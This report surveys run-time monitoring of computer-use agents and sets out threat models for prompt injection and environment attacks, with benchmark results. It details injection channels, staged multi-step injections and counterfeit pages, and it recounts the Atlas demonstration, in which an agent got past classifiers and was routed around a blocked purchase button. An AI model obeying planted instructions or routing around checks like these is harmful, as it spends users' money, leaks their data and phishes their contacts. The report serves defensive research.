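# Threat models for run-time monitoring of computer-use agents: prompt injection and environment attacks

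## Computer-use agents, run-time monitors and threat models

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through the interface built for people. A user gives it a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the screen and works towards the goal with clicks, keystrokes and commands. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists ordering products, making reservations and filling out forms as typical jobs. Because the agent acts inside the user's accounts and files, its errors can delete a document, leak a password or send a payment to the wrong person.

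A run-time monitor is a component, separate from the agent, that checks the agent during a task and can raise an alarm or stop an action before it takes effect. It can catch the agent's own mistakes and defend against outside attackers, who have two broad ways to make the agent act against its user's interests. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. In an environment attack, the attacker falsifies a site, an interface or the screen so that the agent does harm while still pursuing the user's task.

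Suppose a user asks the agent to pay this month's electricity bill on the supplier's website. The agent finds the bill, opens the payment page, fills in the details and submits the form. An attacker could interfere with this errand in any of these ways:

- A stranger's message in the user's inbox contains an instruction to send the payment to a different bank account.
- A search result leads the agent to a copy of the supplier's payment page, at an address the attacker controls, and the agent enters the user's card details there.
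- A dialog window covers the genuine page with a notice that the session has expired and a field for the user's password.

The message is a prompt injection. The counterfeit page and the false dialog are environment attacks. The actions they ask for would be normal if they were real, since paying a bill involves entering card details and a user whose session had expired would log in again. Benchmarks already include such hazards. All 300 tasks in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) start from harmless-looking instructions, and 64 of them involve credential phishing and 50 involve pop-ups.

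### The agent's loop

The agent works in a cycle, which Google's developer guide *Computer Use* divides into four steps. The developer's application sends the user's request to the model. The model analyses the request and a screenshot, then proposes an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing text. The application carries out the action. It then captures a new screenshot and the current web address and returns both to the model. The cycle repeats until the model completes the task, an error occurs or someone ends the run.

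The model controls the machine only indirectly. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for the equivalent feature of the Claude models, describes an application that receives each request from the model, translates it into an operation in a virtual environment and sends back the result. A monitor can therefore act after the model proposes an action but before that action changes anything.

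In symbols, let $u$ be the user's task, $o_t$ the observation at step $t$, and $a_t$ the action that the agent then proposes. The trajectory before step $t$ is the record

$$\tau_{t-1} = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

The agent chooses $a_t$ based on $u$, $\tau_{t-1}$ and $o_t$. Executing the action puts the machine into a new state, which produces the next observation $o_{t+1}$. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar notation and adds a memory that persists from one task to the next. It also treats the environment's response as non-deterministic, so the same click can produce different screens.

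An observation can take several forms. A screenshot gives the agent only pixels, so it has to tell real buttons from pictures of buttons. Page text is easier to read but loses the layout. Many agents also receive the accessibility tree, a structured description of the interface built for screen readers and similar aids. A browser derives it from the document object model (DOM), its internal representation of a page's elements, attributes and text. Mozilla's *Accessibility tree* lists four properties for each object: a name, a description, a role (such as button, list or navigation bar) and a state (such as whether a box is ticked). The supplier's payment button might have the name "Pay now" and the role "button". Desktop programs can have such trees too. Chromium's *Accessibility Overview* describes a tree that models the entire interface as a concept shared by the accessibility systems of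 all the platforms Chromium supports.

Even together, these sources give incomplete information. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that relevant state may be hidden, delayed or stale when the agent acts, and that one stream of observations can mix legitimate interface content with text that an attacker controls.

Actions vary as much as observations do. The simplest is a single click, but Anthropic's models can also return a batch, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, which the application runs in order. OpenAI recommends in its computer-use guide that developers let its GPT-6 Astra model write code to operate the interface, so one call can contain several actions, loops and conditions. In the electricity example, a single "action" could therefore be a script that opens the site, fills in the form and submits the payment.

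### A monitor and the points at which it can act

A run-time monitor is a function that takes the task, the past trajectory, the current observation and the proposed action, and returns one of two verdicts:

$$m(u, \tau_{t-1}, o_t, a_t) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{flag}\}.$$

How the system responds to a flag is a separate design choice. It may block the action, ask the user to confirm it, or hold it until more evidence comes in.

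The monitor's view is everything it can read when it decides, and in practice this is often narrower than the formula permits. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for ordinary computer use without an attacker, gives the monitor the task, the candidate action, and a screenshot and accessibility tree of the state just before the action, but no history. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), which concerns injections that unfold over long runs, gives the monitor the initial context, the whole trajectory so far and the pending action with its complete arguments. It does not tell the monitor whether an attack is under way or which text the attacker wrote.

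Some systems use more than two verdicts. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan distinguish allowed, unrelated and unsafe actions, but the monitor should block both unrelated and unsafe ones, so their scheme reduces to allow and flag. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for coding agents, adds a real third option, deferral. The monitor holds the effect of an action while the agent continues on a provisional copy, and decides only when the effect would become irreversible. It defers because legitimate work and the first step of an attack often look alike until later events separate them. Deferral works well for a file, which the system can stage and discard. It would help less with the electricity bill, since a payment request takes effect as soon as it leaves the machine and the agent probably needs the supplier's reply to continue.

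A monitor can act on what the agent is about to read. Anthropic runs classifiers over the screenshots and other results that its computer-use tools return. When a classifier detects a possible injection, the system steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. A monitor may also restrict sources without looking at their content. In the formal model of *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the monitor allows or denies each untrusted read as well as each request, and for a read it receives only the name of the source. Acting this early may keep the agent from ever seeing an injection, but the monitor has to judge the text before anyone can tell what the agent will do with it. Siu and colleagues argue that a detector that treats every embedded instruction as an attack will inevitably raise false alarms, because some instructions in documents and e-mails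 come from the user and serve the task.

The monitor can instead check the agent's **proposed action** before it is executed. Google attaches a safety decision to some proposed actions. The application may execute an allowed action at once, but must ask the user before executing one that requires confirmation. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a more formal version, in which the monitor suspends the call, projects the resulting state, and tests that state against a policy. It then either commits the change or discards it and reports back to the agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that checks on outputs can stop attacks that appear benign in the input and can be detected only in the action. For example, the monitor can see a payment to an unfamiliar account regardless of how the message that caused it was worded.

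This position creates two practical difficulties. First, the screen can change between approval and execution, so OpenAI's sample code checks a click again immediately before performing it. Second, a single approval can cover too many actions. Anthropic advises applications that ask a human to confirm consequential actions to do so before each step of a batch, because one batch can complete a multistep action within a single turn. For a script, the monitor must either interpret the code or watch its effects. Hempel and colleagues' monitor watches effects from the edge of an isolated machine, where tool calls and scripts both appear as the same file and network operations.

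Finally, a monitor can judge the **trajectory**, the accumulated record of a run. *BraveGuard* (2026) labels complete runs for this purpose because the safety of one action may depend on earlier file access, later network traffic or the output of a tool. For example, opening a bank statement and sending an attachment to the supplier are each harmless, but doing one after the other may leak the statement. A monitor can also act before the run is complete. *ProjGuard* (Contreras, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) scores the agent's response history at every step and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. If the alert comes only after the decisive action, however, the monitor can end the run and warn the user but cannot recall money already sent.

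A developer can use several positions together. *guardscope* (2026) describes a framework that detects jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules), checks the agent's conduct against its stated goal, and scans the code the agent produces.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, controls and knows, and which components the defender trusts. Claiming that a monitor is effective means little without a threat model, because any monitor fails against an attacker who can rewrite it.

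The attacker wants the agent to produce some effect using the user's authority. Hempel and colleagues list stealing sensitive data, inserting untrusted values into trusted arguments, changing state in ways no trusted party requested, and persisting into later sessions. Replacing the supplier's account number with the attacker's own would insert an untrusted value into a trusted argument.

An attacker can have very little access but know a lot about the target. The attacker in *AgentHijack* (2026) controls one visible image region on a web page that the agent may visit, and cannot alter the user's instruction, the model's weights or the program that turns the model's answers into actions. In the main experiments, however, the attacker optimizes the image against the target model itself. Threat models commonly assume a knowledgeable attacker. *Secure-CUA* (2026) assumes an adversary who may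 know the system's architecture, the model's instructions and any defence, and who can adapt the planted content as the agent proceeds. A monitor that relies on keeping its rules secret would be inadequate against this adversary.

Threat models differ in which components they trust. *Secure-CUA* trusts the user's instruction, the agent's implementation, the browser or operating system, and the interface content supplied by the application's own developer, but it does not assume that the model decides correctly when it reads untrusted material. Hempel and colleagues trust the user, the operator who writes the policy, the host machine and the monitor. Their argument that no effect can bypass the monitor allows for a fully hostile agent. For environment attacks, the critical assumption is the one about the interface. If the defender trusts the application's developer, a counterfeit payment page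 falls outside the threat model, because the attacker is the page's developer. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) has the user compile a list of trusted web domains and e-mail contacts once, and excludes attacks that would compromise a source on that list.

A reasonable threat model for the planted message in the electricity example assumes that the attacker wants the payment to arrive in their own account. They can send the user a message, but cannot change the supplier's website, the browser, the user's instruction or the agent. They know which agent and monitor the user runs and can test wordings on copies of both, but do not know the user's balance or when the agent will open the inbox. The defender trusts the user, the monitor, the browser, the operating system and the supplier's site. The agent tries to follow the user's instruction but may obey the message. If the attacker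 has a look-alike web address instead of the ability to send a message, the threat model describes the counterfeit page, and the monitor needs different evidence.

In both kinds of attack, the user is honest and the attacker cannot tamper with the monitor. Trusting the monitor means assuming that it runs as its developer intended, not that its verdicts are always correct. Hempel and colleagues likewise assume that the language model that decides their deferred cases is benign, but not that it is correct. Because it reads untrusted content, an attacker can try to persuade it too. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "explicit misuse" for cases in which a malicious user gives the agent a harmful task. These cases belong to a different threat model, in which the agent should refuse.

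### Detection, false alarms and attack success

Three rates describe how well a monitor performs. The detection rate is the share of attacked cases that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves the goal defined by the benchmark.

Suppose a tester runs the electricity task 50 times with the planted message and 200 times without it, and that every flag from the monitor stops the run before any money moves. The monitor flags 40 of the attacked runs and 6 of the harmless ones, so its detection rate is 80 percent and its false-alarm rate is 3 percent. In the 10 attacked runs it misses, the agent ignores the message 6 times and pays the attacker 4 times, so the attack success rate is 4 out of 50, or 8 percent. Unlike the other two rates, which describe only the monitor,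 the attack success rate also depends on the agent, so a low rate may be due more to a cautious agent than to a good monitor. A high detection rate is not enough to show that a monitor is good either, because a monitor that flags every run detects every attack.

A monitor's rates can also depend on whether a case is a piece of content, a single action or a whole run. *Blocking at the Boundary* counts actions, and requires the monitor to let normal steps pass even in a run under attack. The monitor should block an action only if it advances the attacker's aim and depends on the injected content. An action depends on that content if, without the attack, the agent would not have proposed the same effect or would have proposed it with different details. The monitor should therefore let the agent open the supplier's site but block a payment to the stranger's account. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan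 measure single actions and full tasks separately, because a model may judge isolated actions well without making the whole task any safer.

Attack success is similarly ambiguous. *AgentHijack* measures it at separate stages of the screenshot loop, and an attack that influences the model's answer can still fail before the machine executes anything. In the electricity bill example, a benchmark might record a success when the agent opens the stranger's message and plans to comply, when it types in the new account number, or only when it submits the payment. Each choice would give a different success rate for the same runs.

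## Prompt injection through what the agent reads

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker's text enters the agent's observation, and the agent treats it as an instruction and takes an action that serves the attacker. The attack is possible because language models cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data, a weakness that Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) start from in *RedTeamCUA*.

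Agents need text written by strangers, such as product reviews, invoices and forum answers, to do their work, so a stranger's authorship alone doesn't make text an injection. *Blocking at the Boundary* distinguishes between using such text to supply a value and letting it steer a decision. A supplier's e-mail supplies a value when the agent copies the amount due from it into the payment form. If the agent makes an extra payment because an e-mail contains a request for one, the e-mail is steering a decision, which the user never gave it the authority to do.

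### Exposure, compliance and harm

Exposure occurs when the planted text enters an observation. Compliance occurs when the agent proposes an action because of that text. Harm occurs when such an action takes effect and achieves the attacker's goal. In the electricity example, the agent is exposed when it opens the stranger's message, complies when it starts to enter the stranger's account number, and does harm when it submits the payment.

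Harm requires compliance and compliance requires exposure, so the probability of harm is a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{compliance} \mid \text{exposure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{compliance}).$$

A monitor can reduce the risk of exposure by withholding a suspicious message, the risk of compliance by warning the agent about it, and the risk of harm by blocking the payment.

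The product also explains why a low attack success rate can mislead. An agent that cannot navigate to the inbox will never pay the stranger, whether or not it would obey the message. A more capable successor might read the message and obey it.

### Where an attacker can plant instructions

An attacker may control a whole web page or only a comment on it. Liao and colleagues let their attacker write only where a site normally accepts text from users, and they criticise earlier tests for assuming control of the whole page. Their attacker does not know the user's request and must guess it from the page. For example, someone who sends an agent to a thread about installing a program probably wants to install that program. Their benchmark tests only cases in which this guess is correct, so its attack success rates apply to well-placed comments and would overstate the danger of a random one.

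Messages require even less access, since the attacker needs only an address or an account on the same service. Agents may also be more likely to follow instructions in them. Of the three platforms that Liao and colleagues tested, attacks succeeded most often through RocketChat, an open-source alternative to the workplace chat program Slack. The researchers suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a public comment, and that sending out data seems natural in a program made for sending things. Attackers can also use calendar invitations. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes a stage demonstration in August 2026 in which a malicious invitation led the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser to take over a whole PC within about five seconds. Perplexity has since fixed the flaw.

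To inject a prompt through a document, the attacker must be able to edit a file that the agent will open or put a new one where the agent will look. Even a trustworthy program can return the attacker's text when it opens the file. *Blocking at the Boundary* therefore treats content as potentially attacker-influenced even when a trusted tool returns it.

Instructions can also appear openly on the screen. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) call this visual prompt injection in *VPI-Bench*. Their attacker knows neither the user's request nor the agent's design, and places visible instructions in space the attacker legitimately controls, such as their own shop page or an e-mail. A person would usually notice such text, but the threat model assumes that nobody is watching. Agents can read the text whether they work from screenshots or from the page's code. This attacker needs far less knowledge than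 the one in *AgentHijack*, who optimizes an image against the target model.

Some of what an agent reads never appears on the screen. Every tool comes with a description of what it does, and some agents also load skills, which are packaged instructions for particular jobs. An attacker who can edit a tool's description can plant instructions in it without changing the tool's code. The attacker must know or guess which tools the user has installed and which tasks will involve them. There is little opening for this attack if the agent's only tools are the clicks and keystrokes supplied by its developer, but more if it has many third-party tools. A monitor that reads only screenshots and web pages would miss the injection, because the agent receives tool descriptions before it looks at any page.

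Memory carries planted text from one session into another. eWeek's *ChatGPT Atlas Vulnerability Turns AI Browser Into Weapon* (2025) reports research by the security firm LayerX in which attackers could insert hidden commands into ChatGPT's memory through Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. The attacker needs access only once, for long enough to save the text. The instruction may then surface while the agent is paying an electricity bill, days after the agent was exposed to it on an unrelated page. The current screen would not show the monitor where the instruction came from.

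### Benchmarks from 2025

Liao and colleagues studied web content that leads to harm on the user's own machine. They connected a virtual Ubuntu desktop to private copies of three web platforms: RocketChat, the file-sharing service ownCloud and a forum similar to Reddit. In each test, the agent has to read something online and then act locally, for example by installing software or changing a system setting. The planted text is meant to make the agent delete files, disable a service or send private files to the attacker. The benchmark pairs each of nine benign goals with each of 24 adversarial goals, which gives 216 combinations. The user's request can be general or specific, and the injection can be in ordinary language or code, so each combination has four versions, for a total of 864 test examples.

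The main experiments place the agent directly on the page that contains the injection, so exposure is certain. A script then checks whether the attacker's goal was reached, which gives the attack success rate. Because an agent may try to comply and fail, a language model also reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent pursued the goal. This gives the attempt rate, which approximates compliance. Each example runs three times and counts as a success if any run succeeds, so the rates are higher than for a single run.

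| Agent | Attempt rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, user stops the attack when asked | 14.1% | 7.6% |

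The gap between attempt and success rates is largest when the attacker wants to steal data. No agent leaked a file through ownCloud or the forum, although attempt rates for these goals ranged from 8 to 88 percent. Stealing a file takes several steps, such as finding it, copying its contents and posting them, while deleting one can take a single command. Liao and colleagues infer that more capable agents would complete more of these thefts unless defences also improve.

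Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI, had built-in checks that asked the user to confirm critical actions and warned of suspected injections. The last row of the table is for a simulated user who stops the attack whenever one of these checks appears. If the user instead approves everything, the attack success rate rises to 30.9 percent, so much of the protection came from the user.

A further experiment made agents start from the beginning of the task and find the planted text themselves. It used 50 examples selected because they had produced the highest success rates, so the results do not describe the benchmark as a whole. Liao and colleagues inspected each run by hand, and their counts make it possible to calculate the three factors separately. With the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 runs never reached the injection, 3 ignored it, 7 tried to comply but failed, and 25 ended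 in harm:

$$\frac{35}{50} \times \frac{32}{35} \times \frac{25}{32} = 50\%.$$

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had the same attack success rate as the older model, but for different reasons. It reached the injection in all 50 runs, recognised it as an attack in 25, and completed the attacker's goal in the other 25. Its rate of compliance after exposure was therefore 50 percent, against 91 percent for the older model, and the attacks that failed did so because it recognised them, not by accident. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, was nearly as competent but much less cautious. It detected the injection in only 3 of 46 counted runs, and 38 ended in harm, an attack success rate of 83 percent.

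The attack succeeded less often when the user's request was more specific, presumably because the request left fewer details for the planted text to fill in. Giving the agent an accessibility tree could also lower the success rate, but sometimes made the agent worse at the user's task.

Cao and colleagues tested visible injections in 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an e-mail client. The attacker's text arrives as a chat message, an e-mail or a pop-up advertisement on the shopping, travel and news sites. About 72 percent of the cases require access to the user's system, and the rest need only a browser. More than half of the cases combine theft of private information with an unauthorized action, such as changing a file or sending a message.

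Agents with access to the whole computer completed the attacker's task in up to 51 percent of cases on certain platforms, and agents confined to a browser did so in up to 100 percent. These are maximum rates, so they do not show how a typical agent performed on a typical site. The timing of the injection made little difference. Agents were more likely to adopt a planted instruction if it was related to the user's task, which suggests that attackers benefit from guessing the task well. Agents sometimes carried out only part of the malicious task, but even that can expose private data.

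In VPI-Bench, three language models vote on whether an attack was attempted and whether it succeeded. Liao and colleagues object to a similar design in OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues that tests agents in a virtual desktop environment. Its automated judge reads the record of the attack, so the planted text might mislead the judge as well as the agent. The same objection applies to VPI-Bench and to Liao and colleagues' own attempt rates, though scripts determine their success rates. Liao and colleagues also note that the browser in OS-Harm is not isolated from the live web, which makes web attacks harder to test safely. OS-Harm is therefore more useful for studying injections that reach an agent through desktop applications than for studying attacks that pass from a web page to the local machine.

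### Developers' figures from 2026

Most of the agents in those benchmarks are now old, and developers have since published results for newer ones. Comparing the results requires care because the tests differ in what the agent controls, how many attempts the attacker gets and which safeguards are active.

Anthropic tested its earlier browser agents against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 8.0 percent of cases with the model alone and in 1.4 percent with improved safeguards. These rates exclude attacks that the model never encountered.

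The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's report on the model's capabilities and safety, gives much higher figures for an agent that operates a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, so a model's resistance in one kind of work is a poor guide to its resistance in another.

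The effect of repetition is informative too. If each attempt had an independent probability $p$ of success, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success with $p = 0.178$ and $k = 200$ would be practically 100 percent. The observed figure was 78.6 percent, so they were not independent. Attacks probably succeeded easily in some scenarios and failed in others whatever variation the attacker tried. For an attacker who targets one particular user, the success rate after many attempts matters more than the rate on the first. An attacker who posts one comment for thousands of agents to read can benefit from even a low rate on a single attempt.

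In July 2026, Anthropic reported much lower rates for Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder, which cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Zero successes in 129 independent trials would still be consistent with a true rate of about 2 percent. The result also covers only browsers, so it does not establish that the model would do equally well with a whole desktop.

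Tests by the security company Gray Swan, which are not limited to computer use, allow a comparison between developers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0 percent of cases against Opus 5, 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Later Gray Swan results, reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, range from 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 percent for a model from Nvidia. This range makes it unsafe to assume that strong resistance has become normal. The same monitor might rarely have to deal with a model following injected instructions in one deployment, and have to do so constantly in another that uses a different model.

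### Staged injection

The attacks described so far can succeed with one planted instruction and one bad action. In a staged injection, the planted content takes effect through several connected steps while the agent continues the user's task. *Blocking at the Boundary* requires a staged injection to have three properties: the attacker tailors the content to the expected workflow, at least two causally connected steps advance the attacker's goal, and the agent still produces the kind of result the user asked for.

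One of its cases involves an agent that reconciles refunds for a shop. In a normal run, the agent issues two approved refunds and notes that another order has already been refunded. In the attacked run, the response to the first refund includes an added summary in which the earlier refund for that other order bounced. The agent checks the order, amount and recipient against genuine records, and all three match. Three steps after reading the summary, it refunds the order again, for $3,612.59, and lists the refund in its final report as a correction.

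Each step is reasonable by itself. Reading the response to a refund is part of the job, checking the records is good practice, and the user wanted the agent to issue refunds. The recipient is a real customer and the amount is correct. Only the reason for the payment is false, and the agent got it from a passage it read several steps earlier.

In the notation of the previous section, the agent reads the injection in an observation $o_s$ and takes the harmful action $a_t$ later, with $s < t$. A monitor that receives only the task, the current observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$ may have no evidence that anything is wrong. Even a monitor that receives the whole trajectory has to identify which earlier passage led to the action. By then the agent may have restated the attacker's claim in its own words, making it look like the agent's own conclusion.

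The refund case is also close to the boundary between prompt injection and environment attacks, because the planted summary steers the agent with a false report about the world. It belongs here because the attacker planted text that controlled a decision the user had not authorized it to control.

These attacks require more of the attacker than leaving a comment for any agent to read. The attacker in *Blocking at the Boundary* may know or infer the user's task, the likely tools and the main steps of the work, and may rehearse on a similar system. Once the run begins, the attacker cannot observe it or change the planted content. The paper reports 479 confirmed attacks on Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Of these, 62 took two steps, 237 took three, and 180 took four or more. In 387 cases the agent still produced what the user had originally asked for, so the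 user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

The collection contains only attacks that worked, some only after earlier designs failed. It shows that staged injection is possible across many kinds of office and programming work, but not how often a new attempt would succeed. Claude Code and Codex also work mainly through files and commands instead of a screen. The closest computer-use example the paper cites is StepJack, which divides a malicious goal into harmless-looking steps along a chain of pages the agent visits. The same paper proposes an auditor that tries to trace each part of a pending action back to its source.

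### The Atlas demonstration of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, researchers from the cybersecurity firm Zenity presented attacks on commercial browser agents at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. In *Grand Theft Atlas*, Zenity's own account of the attacks on Atlas, a user asks the agent to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a thread on X. A comment planted under the post leads the agent to a website that the attacker controls, and instructions there send it to WhatsApp Web, where the user is already logged in. The agent reads the contact list and sends a phishing message to every contact from the user's account.

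The attacker needed a comment, a website and a good guess about what readers of the thread might ask an agent to do, but not the user's password or a flaw in WhatsApp. The same-origin policy in browsers normally prevents a page from one origin from reading or controlling a page from another. It does not constrain an agent that works across tabs, because the agent acts as the user in all of them. The comment on X could therefore affect a WhatsApp account even though the two sites were not connected.

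Zenity considered Atlas the most hardened browser of its kind it had tested. Classifiers examined the page for signs of an attack, another check tested whether the user meant to act on a sensitive site, and its instructions required the agent to ask before sending messages. The researchers got past all of these. Atlas marked WhatsApp as sensitive and displayed a red warning while it sent the messages, which shows that a monitor's flag is of little use if the agent can continue anyway.

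In another demonstration, Atlas filled a shopping cart on Amazon and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. A limit in the browser's code prevented it from pressing the final purchase button, and the researchers never overcame that limit. But the purchase went through when Atlas asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Zenity concludes that developers need fixed limits in code and should not rely on judgments about whether something looks malicious. The purchase only partly supports this, because the fixed limit was stronger than the classifiers but covered only one button, and Atlas could get the order placed another way.

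The demonstration shows that the attack worked on a real product, but it does not measure how often the attack would work. The researchers could also study the defences for as long as they liked and revise their approach after each failure. A benchmark that allows 15 or 200 automated attempts does not reproduce those conditions, so a very low attack success rate on the benchmark is consistent with a successful demonstration.

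Zenity and OpenAI give different accounts of whether the problem has been fixed. Zenity reported the attacks on 11 January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged them on 17 February. Zenity maintains that there is no patch, because such agents are meant to act on what they read. The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that an update earlier in the year had addressed the issue and that the protections extended to the browser features of the new ChatGPT app. Both statements could be true if the update blocked the demonstrated attacks but left the general weakness in place. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports that OpenAI had already planned to discontinue Atlas on 9 August.

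Zenity found more than 20 security issues across products from five companies. SC Media reports that the researchers made Anthropic's browser extension send phishing e-mails and used Comet to steal every password from a user's 1Password account. Only Google fixed every flaw Zenity reported to it. The other four companies said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or did not consider them worth fixing.

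## Environment attacks and where they differ from prompt injection

In an environment attack, the agent keeps pursuing the user's task but is deceived about what it is interacting with. In the electricity example, entering the card details would be correct if the counterfeit payment page really belonged to the supplier.

An attacker can falsify a single control on an otherwise genuine page, for example by adding a second card-number field that sends them whatever the agent types. They can also send an e-mail in the supplier's name, claiming that the company has changed banks and giving a new account number. This is close to prompt injection, because in both cases the attacker's text leads the agent to pay the wrong account. But the e-mail supplies only false information, and the instruction to pay still comes from the user.

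Let $\hat{e}(a_t)$ be the effect that the screen leads the agent to expect from action $a_t$, and let $e(a_t)$ be its actual effect. In an environment attack, $\hat{e}(a_t)$ serves the user's task $u$ while $e(a_t)$ serves the attacker, so the two must differ. They can be identical in a prompt injection, as when an agent obeys a planted comment by posting a private file on a forum and the file is posted as the agent expected.

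### Other uses of the term

Researchers use terms similar to "environment attack" for different things. *EIA* (Liao, Mo et al., 2024) introduced the term "environmental injection attack" and classed the attack as a form of indirect prompt injection. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) applies the term to any text or image that an attacker plants in a website to steer other people's agents. One of its examples is an ordinary prompt injection, a text instructing the agent to offer a particular motorcycle whatever else the user requires.

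Benchmarks for web agents are no more consistent. *SecureWebArena* (2025) groups pop-ups, deceptive advertisements and indirect prompt injections together as environment-level attacks. All four environment-level attacks in *ANGLER* (2026) insert hostile content into the website and leave the user's instruction unchanged, and one of them is plain indirect prompt injection. *Harness Matters* (2026) comes closest to the distinction drawn here. It separates malicious prompt injection from deceptive website design, describing the first by where the planted instruction appears and how it is worded, and the second by how the interface misleads the agent. A deceptive site might add an extra form field before the real ones, or show fake reviews and user counts.

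Almost every attack on an agent with an honest user arrives through the environment, so "environmental" describes where the attacker's content is, not how it works. In this report, an environment attack is one that works by showing the agent something false. An instruction planted in a pop-up is therefore still a prompt injection. A false form field counts as an environment attack even if its inventors call it an injection.

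What an attacker can falsify depends on their access. Zhang, Li and colleagues distinguish attackers who run or develop the site from ordinary users who can only upload content. A developer can add working buttons and fields anywhere on the page, while an ordinary user can usually add only a picture of a button, for example in a product photo.

### OS-Blind

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, by Ding, Zhai and colleagues, presents OS-Blind, a benchmark that tests agents whose users ask for nothing harmful. The agent works from screenshots of a virtual Ubuntu desktop with eight applications, including Chrome, LibreOffice and an imitation of Gmail. The 300 tasks, which two experts wrote by hand, fall into 12 categories and two clusters.

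The first cluster contains "environment-embedded threats", in which the task's environment is dangerous. For example, a web address in the task may lead to a phishing page. The second cluster contains "agent-initiated harms", in which everything looks normal but the agent's actions cause the damage. The agent might forward a document containing passwords to somebody outside the company.

Only the first cluster counts as environment attacks here, and not all of its tasks clearly fit the definition. The phishing and pop-up tasks fit best because they involve pages and pop-ups that pretend to be something else. The gambling and extremist sites are real ones that the researchers found online, and they may be exactly what they look like. Counting by cluster also leaves out some malware tasks in the second cluster that involve a malicious script disguised as a routine update.

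The researchers judge harm by outcome. Opening a phishing page is safe in their scheme, and submitting personal information to it is not. For each task, experts wrote down which actions would count as harmful, and any one of them is enough. GPT-4o then compared the agent's run with this description for the 250 tasks without pop-ups. To check the automated judge, the researchers had human experts label all 250 tasks for two systems and calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. In its simplest form, it is

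$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The judge reached 0.945 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.864 for CoAct-1, a system in which one model divides the task among others. Both values are high, so errors by the judge probably explain little of the results.

A program can score the pop-up tasks from the coordinates of the agent's click, so they need no judge. An attack succeeds when the agent clicks the option to trust the pop-up instead of the one to reject it. This criterion is looser than the one for phishing, because clicking a false button doesn't necessarily harm the user.

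As in *RedTeamCUA*, each task runs three times, and the attack counts as successful if any run ends in harm. The table gives attack success rates for one open model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and two Claude models from late 2025.

| Category | Tasks | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential phishing | 64 | 98.4% | 75.0% | 57.8% |
| Risky financial sites | 20 | 100.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
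| Pop-ups | 50 | 100.0% | 94.0% | 44.0% |
| Illegal content | 25 | 100.0% | 84.0% | 48.0% |
| **First cluster** | 159 | 99.4% | 82.4% | 54.7% |
| Data exfiltration | 25 | 96.0% | 92.0% | 44.0% |
| Malware deployment | 32 | 87.5% | 50.0% | 28.1% |
| System sabotage | 14 | 78.6% | 42.9% | 21.4% |
| Code injection | 13 | 61.5% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Fraud and forgery | 19 | 100.0% | 42.1% | 31.6% |
| Deceptive agreements | 13 | 100.0% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
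| Misinformation | 13 | 92.3% | 46.2% | 23.1% |
| Harassment | 12 | 100.0% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| **Second cluster** | 141 | 90.1% | 62.4% | 40.4% |

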